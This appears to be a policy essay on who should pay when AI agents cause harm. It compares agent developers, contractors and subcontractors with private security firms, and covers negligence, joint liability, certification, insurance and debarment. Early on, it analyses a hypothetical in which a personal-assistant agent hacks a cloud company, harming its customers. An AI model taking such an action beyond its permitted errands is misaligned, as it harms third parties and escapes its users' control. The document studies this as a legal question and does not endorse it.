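The table shows what reasonable care might have required of each party. The last column applies one version of strict liability the group discussed, in which the model developer, the firm that built the agent and any business deploying it would share liability from the start.

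| Party | What reasonable care might have required | Under shared strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses | Liable |
| Maker of the browser tool | Perhaps block known harmful sites, though the tool worked correctly | Not among the firms named |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent follows instructions; provide ways to supervise it; disclose remaining risks | Liable |
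| Alice | What a reasonable non-technical user would do, such as telling the agent to ask first | Not liable, since she is a private user |
| Cloud company Z | Take normal security precautions, which it did | Can claim |
| Z's other customers | Nothing | Can claim |

A negligence claim may fail here even though the victims did nothing wrong. Y might not owe Z or its customers a duty of care, because Y would then owe one to everyone its agent could conceivably affect. Hacking might also be too remote from a personal assistant's ordinary errands to be foreseeable. Some members of the group replied that people already know agents behave unpredictably, so firms that release them should expect surprises. A court would have to limit that argument to particular kinds of harm, since otherwise every harm would count as foreseeable.

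The group also considered the possibility that the agent had hacked Z even though every party had taken reasonable care. Under negligence law, the victims would then bear the loss.

Strict liability would compensate injured people without a long inquiry into who was at fault. Under one version, a single firm would pay first and then recover contributions from the others. Some members compared agents to the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water escaped and flooded a neighbour's mine. Others did not want to treat agents as dangerous things. They also worried that open-ended liability would keep firms out of the market, and that firms would take less care if careful and careless ones were equally liable.

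A careful firm still saves money under strict liability because it has fewer accidents to pay for, so the worry that strict liability discourages care is weaker than it sounds. The worry about open-ended liability is more serious. To address it, the group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount owed, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent.

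### When the loss is purely financial

The benefits claimants lost money through late fees and moving costs, but the agent did not injure anyone or damage property. American courts generally don't let people sue strangers for negligence over purely financial losses, because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove away nearby residents.

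The claimants have a reasonable argument for an exception. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, even though the builder's contract was with the restaurant's landlord. An important factor was that the work was intended to affect the restaurant. The benefits contractors were checking particular people's payments, so their work was also directed at the people who lost money. But not every state would accept this reasoning.

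| Route | Whom it can reach | Result for purely financial losses |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any firm that was careless | Usually fails, unless the court accepts an exception |
| Employer's liability | Subcontractor, for its reviewer | The same, because it depends on the reviewer's negligence |
| Non-delegable duty | Mainly the agency | Can restore the payments, but probably not recover other losses |
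| Product liability, US or EU | Developer and prime contractor | Fails |
| Discrimination law | Agency, and perhaps a contractor acting for it | Can succeed, but only if there was discrimination |

Under the European directive, people can claim compensation only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a claimant who became clinically depressed after an eviction might be able to claim for the illness and the resulting financial losses. A neighbour who paid the same fees but stayed well could claim nothing.

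### Dividing $1.08 million

Suppose that a court allows the negligence claims, and that the late fees and other losses average $900 per person. The total is then $1.08 million, which happens to equal the payments withheld. The court finds the developer 10% at fault, the prime contractor 30% and the subcontractor 60%, but the subcontractor has only $100,000.

The result depends on whether each firm is liable only for its own share of the loss or for all of it (joint and several liability).

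| | Developer | Prime contractor | Subcontractor | Claimants receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the loss | $108,000 | $324,000 | $648,000 | |
| Each pays only its share | $108,000 | $324,000 | $100,000 | $532,000 |
| Each is liable for the whole | $245,000 | $735,000 | $100,000 | $1,080,000 |

If each firm pays only its share, the claimants bear the missing $548,000 and receive about $443 each on average instead of $900. If each firm is liable for the whole, the solvent firms make up the difference. The table assumes they split it in proportion to their fault, so the prime contractor pays three times as much as the developer.

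That split isn't guaranteed. The claimants could collect all $1.08 million from the developer, which would then have to seek reimbursement from the others. If it could recover only $324,000 from the prime contractor and $100,000 from the subcontractor, it would pay $656,000 despite being only 10% at fault.

American states use different rules. California makes each firm liable for all the financial losses but only for its own share of the compensation for distress. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole only if it was more than half at fault. Under that rule, only the subcontractor in the invented case would owe the full amount, and it can't pay.

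### What the subcontractor's indemnity is worth

Suppose the subcontractor has also promised to cover everything the prime contractor has to pay. Each firm is liable for the whole loss. The two solvent firms have paid the claimants in full, with $270,000 coming from the developer and $810,000 from the prime contractor.

Without the indemnity, the developer and the prime contractor could each ask the subcontractor to repay what they had paid beyond their own shares, which would be $162,000 for the developer and $486,000 for the prime contractor. If they divided the subcontractor's $100,000 in proportion to those claims, the prime contractor would get $75,000. With the indemnity, the prime contractor could claim the full $810,000, and its part of the $100,000 would rise by about $8,000, to about $83,000.

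If each firm pays only its share, the indemnity can reduce what the claimants recover. The prime contractor pays its $324,000 and demands the same amount from the subcontractor, which already owes the claimants $648,000. If the prime contractor and the claimants divide the subcontractor's $100,000 in proportion to what each is owed, the prime contractor gets about $33,000, and the claimants' total falls from $532,000 to about $499,000.

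Courts also tend to require clear wording before they let a firm use an indemnity to recover the cost of its own carelessness. Even a well-drafted indemnity is worth little unless an insurer, a parent company or money set aside in advance backs it.

### Who should pay

One option is to hold the party nearest the harm liable, which here is the subcontractor. It ran the agent every day and could have stopped it on the first morning. The rule is also easy to apply, because claimants can find out who was running the agent without understanding how the model works. Liability would also give the subcontractor a good financial reason to watch its alerts.

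A subcontractor with little money has much less reason to take precautions, because it loses the same $100,000 in a moderate failure as in a catastrophe. Suppose hiring another reviewer would cost $60,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $1.08 million loss from 20% to 10%. The reviewer would be worth hiring overall, because this would save an average of $108,000 a year. The next table shows whether the hire would also be worthwhile for the firm making the decision.

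| Firm deciding | Amount it could lose | Average yearly saving | Would it pay $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor with $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Subcontractor able to pay its full share | $648,000 | $64,800 | Yes |
| Prime contractor liable only for its share | $324,000 | $32,400 | No |
| Prime contractor liable for the whole | $735,000 | $73,500 | Yes |

Making only the nearest party pay also rewards hiring poorly funded subcontractors. They can bid less because they spend less on precautions, and they can't pay for the harm that results. If each firm pays only its share, the prime contractor gains too. If it had run the agent itself, it might have been 90% at fault and owed $972,000. By hiring a subcontractor with almost no money, it reduces that to $324,000, and the claimants bear most of the difference.

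Another answer is to hold liable the party best able to prevent the harm, on the principle that liability should fall where it will change behaviour at the lowest cost. That party is the developer if the model misread a document, because one correction would protect every client, and the prime contractor if the instruction was careless. This approach is the fairest when the cause is known, and it gives developers a reason to look for faults that nobody further down the chain can see.

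Somebody has to establish the cause of the harm before liability can be divided. Each firm has a reason to argue that another could have prevented the harm more easily, and the claimants would have to pay lawyers and experts while the firms argued. The effect on hiring depends on how broadly a court defines prevention. If the court considers only who could have stopped the agent when the harm occurred, the prime contractor can still hire the cheapest bidder. If it also considers who could have chosen a better subcontractor, the prime contractor has to check whether the bidder employs enough reviewers.

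The remaining option is joint liability, which in effect makes whichever firm can pay do so. Its great advantage is that claimants, who had no say in choosing the firms, get compensated. It also makes solvent firms careful about their partners, since a prime contractor that may have to pay a subcontractor's debts will ask to see the subcontractor's accounts.

The drawback is that a firm may pay far more than its fault justifies. A developer can't easily inspect a subcontractor it has never heard of, so holding the developer liable for that subcontractor's mistakes would raise the developer's costs without making the subcontractor more careful. The developer might then refuse to supply small integrators. Prime contractors might stop hiring small subcontractors, including careful ones, and leave the work to a few large companies.

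These objections apply much more strongly to the developer than to the prime contractor, which chose the subcontractor, negotiated its price and could have demanded proof that it was able to pay. It would therefore make sense for a prime contractor to be liable for the share of any subcontractor it hires, and for a developer to pay only its own share. In the invented case, the developer would pay $108,000, the subcontractor $100,000 and the prime contractor the remaining $872,000.

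This arrangement would be hard on a prime contractor that had checked its subcontractor thoroughly and been deceived. But if the subcontractor can't pay, either the prime contractor or the claimants must bear the loss, and only the prime contractor had a chance to choose someone else. The rule would also have to cover every tier of subcontractor, or a prime contractor could avoid liability by putting another company with no money between itself and whoever runs the agent.

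## Certification, insurance and exclusion from contracts

A prime contractor that has to pay for its subcontractor's mistakes will choose subcontractors more carefully, but somebody has to sue first, and few people sue over $900. A client can put pressure on contractors without going to court by hiring only companies that an outside body has certified, requiring them to carry insurance, and no longer hiring the ones that behave badly. Governments have tried all three with private security contractors.

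### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

In September 2008, a year after the Nisour Square shootings, 17 governments agreed on the Montreux Document. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks, and the United States, Iraq and Afghanistan took part. The document sets out what international law already required of the state that hires a security company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. It also lists good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it, but it created no new law and no body enforces it.

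The International Code of Conduct followed in November 2010 and applies to the companies themselves. Signatories promise to limit their use of force, vet their guards, train them with the weapons they carry, report incidents and give outsiders a way to complain. About 700 companies had signed by 2013, which was easy because nobody checked whether they kept their promises. That year governments, companies and civil society groups set up the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to check compliance, but most signatories never joined.

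PSC.1, an American standard published in 2012 with the Pentagon's support, turned the Code's promises into management requirements specific enough to audit. ISO 18788, an international standard, did the same in 2015. Both are management-system standards, so the auditor checks that the company has procedures for matters such as vetting guards and investigating shootings, and that it follows them. A company can therefore pass and still employ a guard who shoots someone without cause.

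DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, describes the Montreux Document and the Code as the two main international instruments for these companies, but sees persistent gaps in accountability for abuses. UN member states have been negotiating another instrument since 2017.

### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

ICoCA explains that a company must first pass an audit by an accredited certification body against PSC.1, ISO 18788 or another standard that the association recognises. It can then apply for the association's own certificate, which lasts three years. According to an ICoCA factsheet (2020), companies must also submit a self-assessment every year and accept remote and on-the-ground monitoring. Full members are expected to become certified within three years of joining. Affiliates do not need a certificate and cannot vote.

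A client has to check where a certificate applies and whether any certificate it depends on is still valid. The certificate that ICoCA issued to Triple Canopy, an American company, covers security services only in Iraq and Kuwait (ICoCA, 2025). ICoCA certified SGA Security for Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda until September 2028, but that certification depends on an ISO 18788 certificate that was due to expire in June 2026 (ICoCA, 2025). A client hiring SGA in 2027 would need to ask whether the company had renewed the ISO certificate.

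In April 2026 the association had 189 companies, more than half of them certified, and 10 member governments, according to its board minutes (ICoCA, 2026). These are Australia, Belize, Canada, Norway, Panama, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. Joining does not oblige a government to hire only certified companies. Swiss embassies require certification in their contracts, and tenders in Iraq and Somalia increasingly do too. The US State Department announced in 2013 that it would require membership for its main diplomatic protection contract. The Pentagon's standard clause for security contractors instead requires them to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788.

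These requirements are the main reason the association has grown. Its staff told the board that clients drive about 90% of market demand. Some affiliates never seek certification because they can't meet the ISO standard or because no client asks them to.

Other clients undermine the system by choosing contractors on price. Jamie Williamson, the association's executive director, describes a security company that lost a contract with an international organisation because it paid its guards a living wage, which the procurement officer thought too expensive.

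The number of approved certification bodies rose from 8 in 2023 to 15 by June 2025, according to ICoCA (2026). This makes certification easier to get in places such as Egypt and Iraq, but it also gives companies more auditors to choose from. In October 2025, ICoCA's board heard that a member company wanted recognition for a Chinese standard, GB/T 42675, which overlaps 95% with ISO 18788, according to ICoCA minutes (2026). The remaining 5% matters because the Chinese text replaces references to international law, and to bodies like ICoCA, with Chinese equivalents.

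### What happens to a complaint

Anyone can complain to ICoCA if they have been harmed or have reason to believe that a company has broken the Code or is about to. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* promises confidentiality and says the association will take no action without the consent of the person concerned. The association can ask the company to explain itself, help the two sides reach a settlement, and suspend or expel a company that won't cooperate, but it can't order anyone to pay compensation.

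Few people use the procedure. ICoCA counts 57 complaints since it began work, 23 of them against member companies. By comparison, Blackwater itself reported 195 shootings in less than three years. The association's staff speak English, French, Spanish, Italian and German and may ask a civil society group to help with other languages. More member companies operate in Iraq than in any other country, yet an Iraqi injured by a guard would first have to learn that the Geneva association exists and then probably complain through an intermediary.

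The association's website lists 14 complaints for 2025. Its annual report, ICoCA (2025), covers the year to October and lists nine, plus nine more that the association rejected because they did not concern security companies. Neither source gives the outcomes. The website also shows that one company lost its membership or affiliate status in 2025, but not why.

The association sometimes investigates on site. After UN experts alleged human rights violations at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, association staff visited in December 2024 and interviewed guards, managers, police and local residents. They found no credible evidence against SGA, the certified company that guards the mine. But the review covered only the private guards, not the police who also work around the mine, so someone injured by the police would have learned nothing from it about who was responsible.

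### The guards at Gaza's aid sites

In May 2025 a new American organisation, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, began distributing food in Gaza, backed by Israel and the United States. It hired Safe Reach Solutions, a logistics company, to run its four sites. Safe Reach Solutions hired UG Solutions, a North Carolina company, which recruited several hundred armed guards. The Israeli military chose the sites, all in areas it controlled.

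Two UG Solutions contractors told reporters that colleagues had fired live ammunition, sometimes towards Palestinians collecting food, and had thrown stun grenades into crowds when there was no threat. Associated Press' *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025) also drew on videos, text messages and internal reports, one of which recorded injuries at 31% of distributions over two weeks in June. The contractors said that nobody had tested whether the guards could handle a gun safely, and that draft rules on the use of force arrived three days after distributions began.

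The companies disputed much of this:

- Safe Reach Solutions said that there had been no serious injuries at its sites, and that guards had fired live rounds into the ground, away from civilians, in scattered incidents early on.
- UG Solutions said its recruiting included background checks and tests of weapons proficiency. It would not comment on the video without seeing it. It later told NDTV's *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza* that its staff mainly used bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray.
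- The foundation said it had investigated at once, and denied the report, citing video footage and sworn statements (Associated Press' *Organization denies AP report that US contractors at its Gaza food distribution*).

The guards' conduct accounts for only part of the harm. The UN reported that 2,613 people were killed while seeking aid in Gaza during the foundation's five months of operation, mostly near its sites. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *The New Humanitarian Actors* (2026) notes that most of the killings around the sites have been attributed to Israeli soldiers. Israel's military said its troops fired only warning shots, and denied deliberately shooting at innocent civilians.

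Neither Safe Reach Solutions nor UG Solutions is known to have held a certificate under the Code. The association accepts complaints only about its members and affiliates, so it has no power over a company that does not join. The foundation's backers could have insisted on certification. One of them, the United States, is a member of the association with a seat on its board, and it pledged $30 million to the foundation in June 2025. ICoCA's *Recommendations for Humanitarian Organisations Contracting Private Security Providers* (2022) had already urged donors to make sure that aid groups hiring guards in Ukraine chose companies by recognised standards.

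Certification might have helped with some of the alleged failings, because an auditor would have asked for the rules on the use of force and the weapons training records before the guards started work. But an audit of UG Solutions would not have moved the sites or controlled the soldiers around them. PNGO Portal (2025), a Palestinian source, argues in a factsheet that the whole model contradicted the Montreux Document, which is addressed to governments.

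In July 2025 four members of Congress warned both companies that they and their staff might face criminal and civil liability, and asked them to preserve their records (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Van Hollen, Castro, Jacobs Demand U.S. Security Companies Answer*, 2025). Distribution stopped with the ceasefire in October, and the foundation closed in November. Wyoming had dissolved Safe Reach Solutions on October 7 because it had no registered agent on file, according to The Intercept (2025). The allegations evidently did not deter the Board of Peace, the American-led body overseeing reconstruction, which by February 2026 was discussing a new role in Gaza with UG Solutions (The New Arab, *US firm in Gaza aid programme, criticised by UN, in talks*).

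### Whether certification changes conduct

There is little direct evidence about security companies. The Harvard clinic thinks a lack of industry support and political will has limited what the Code and the Montreux Document achieve, but it did not measure their effect. The association says recertification rarely uncovers significant problems because the association monitors companies throughout. Recertification would also rarely uncover such problems if the monitoring and the audits were both missing them.

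Research on other industries gives good reason to worry about auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

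An audit can therefore change conduct, but companies usually pick and pay their own auditors, and that arrangement failed in Gujarat. It also failed in Karachi, where a garment factory received a certificate for safe working conditions a few weeks before a fire there in 2012 killed more than 250 people.

### Certificates and audits for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the nearest equivalent to ISO 18788 and covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and reviews problems. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's cloud business hold certificates. Like a certified security company, a certified AI firm has shown that it has procedures, but not that a particular agent reads benefit forms correctly.

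In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents. The standard combines checks on a firm's procedures with repeated technical tests, such as attempts to make the agent leak data or exceed its limits, and the startup links it to insurance. This is closer to what clients need, but tests designed to provoke misbehavior may not reveal that an agent misreads one type of document, so clients still have to test the agent on their own files.

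When the EU AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to benefits systems in December 2027, the provider will generally assess its own compliance, without an independent auditor. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In the invented case, it could apply to the developer, if the developer is large enough, but would not apply to the prime contractor or the subcontractor.

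None of these is likely to reach the subcontractor unless a client insists. The subcontractor could apply for ISO/IEC 42001, but the audit would be a serious expense for a company with $100,000. If only the prime contractor has a certificate, the agency learns little about the people watching the alerts. Private security still has this gap 13 years after the association began. In April 2026 its board listed as a priority closer oversight of the smaller firms that certified companies hire.

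A client can close the gap by applying its rule to every firm on the job. Every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project led by TotalEnergies, must belong to the association. The benefits agency could likewise require whichever firm runs the agent to hold a certificate that names that service in its scope. Given the results from Gujarat, the agency should also choose and pay the auditor itself.

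### Insurance as a check on contractors

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to ask how a company prevents them and to charge careless companies more. Whether this protects outsiders depends on whose losses the policy covers.

The Defense Base Act of 1941 requires companies working overseas on US military bases, or under many other US government contracts, to insure their workers against injury and death. It covers workers of any nationality, including subcontractors' employees, whether or not the employer was careless. If a subcontractor fails to buy the insurance, the contractor above it becomes responsible for the benefits. This rule, which has been American law for decades, is much the same as making a prime contractor cover its subcontractor's share of a loss.

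The Act does not compensate people whom those workers harm. A villager shot by an Afghan convoy guard could not claim under it, although the guard could if insurgents shot him. The Act also does less than it could to make the work safer. Another law lets insurers recover the cost of injuries caused by war hazards from the government, so they have little reason to press for safer convoys.

A closer model for AI agents would be compulsory car insurance, which pays the people a driver hits. In the previous calculations, the subcontractor owed $648,000 of a $1.08 million loss but had only $100,000. A policy covering that whole share would mean the claimants were paid in full, even under a rule that made each firm pay only its own part.

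The subcontractor would not buy such a policy voluntarily. With a 20% yearly chance of the loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $129,600 a year (20% of $648,000), before its own costs and profit. Without insurance, the subcontractor can lose at most $100,000, so its average yearly loss is $20,000. The table adds the option of hiring another reviewer for $60,000, which would halve the chance of a loss.

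| Subcontractor's average yearly cost | No extra reviewer | Extra reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Compulsory insurance, priced by risk | $129,600 | $124,800 |
| Compulsory insurance, same price for everyone | $129,600 | $189,600 |

Compulsory insurance gives firms a financial reason to hire a reviewer only if insurers charge lower premiums to firms that do. To set that discount, an insurer has to know how many files each reviewer handles and how often alerts go unanswered, so it would want the same records as the agency.

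In January 2026, new optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for much of the American insurance industry, let insurers write general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley, for example, drafted an exclusion for other business policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers can pay for one client's accident out of many clients' premiums, but their main fear, a reasonable one, is that a bad change to a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

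A general liability policy would probably not have helped the benefit claimants, since it mostly covers injury and property damage. The agency should ask for professional liability insurance, which can cover financial losses from mistakes in a service. It should also read the policy's exclusions itself, because a one-page certificate of insurance may give the policy's limit without mentioning an AI exclusion.

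### Suspension, debarment and Blackwater

The US government can also refuse to do business with a company. Suspension is a temporary exclusion while officials investigate. Debarment lasts for a fixed period, generally up to three years, and normally applies across the federal government. Grounds include fraud and serious failure to perform a contract. Exclusion is meant to protect the government from an unreliable supplier rather than punish the company, so a company can often avoid debarment by replacing managers and accepting outside monitoring. Existing contracts may continue, and an agency head with a compelling reason can still award the company new ones.

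Blackwater's history after Nisour Square shows how a client's dependence on a contractor weakens the threat of exclusion. The State Department stopped its diplomats from travelling by road outside Baghdad's protected zone, but within days Blackwater was escorting them again. In April 2008 the department renewed the company's contract in Iraq for a year. Patrick Kennedy, the official responsible for the department's management, said the department would have to leave Iraq without private security firms.

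Iraq's government ended the arrangement in January 2009 by refusing Blackwater a licence. Triple Canopy took over much of the work that May, 20 months after the shootings. The US State Department could therefore replace Blackwater, but it did so only after Iraq forced it to.

Blackwater renamed itself Xe and kept winning government work. In June 2010 the State Department gave one of its subsidiaries a contract worth about $120 million to guard consulates in Afghanistan. That August the company agreed to pay $42 million over violations of export rules. The settlement left it free to compete for government contracts.

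The Senate Armed Services Committee found that Blackwater had set up a company called Paravant, partly to get work without the Blackwater name, and that Paravant trained Afghan soldiers as a subcontractor to Raytheon. In May 2009 two of Paravant's men shot and killed civilians in Kabul. Debarment can extend to a company's affiliates and to individuals, but someone has to notice the connection first.

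Excluding a company can also fail to exclude the people who ran it. Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, now leads Vectus Global, which Haiti's transitional government hired in March 2025 to help fight gangs. The Harvard clinic reports that the State Department licensed Vectus to export its services. Drone strikes by units Vectus supported had killed at least 1,243 people by January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults with no gang ties.

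A client with alternative suppliers can act much faster. The Pentagon had other developers' models available when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, under powers separate from debarment. The benefits agency's prime contractor could, within weeks, replace a subcontractor whose staff ignored an alert, although the subcontractor's owners could start again under another name. The agency would find it much harder to replace the prime contractor if that company alone held the agent's instructions, the connections to the payment system and the test results.

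The agency can make its threat to fire the contractor believable before anything goes wrong. It could require the prime contractor to hand over copies of the instructions and test files, have a second firm run a small part of the work, and keep enough trained staff to check an ordinary day's 80 stops by hand. Those checks would take one person less than three hours, which is little work for keeping the option to fire the contractor.
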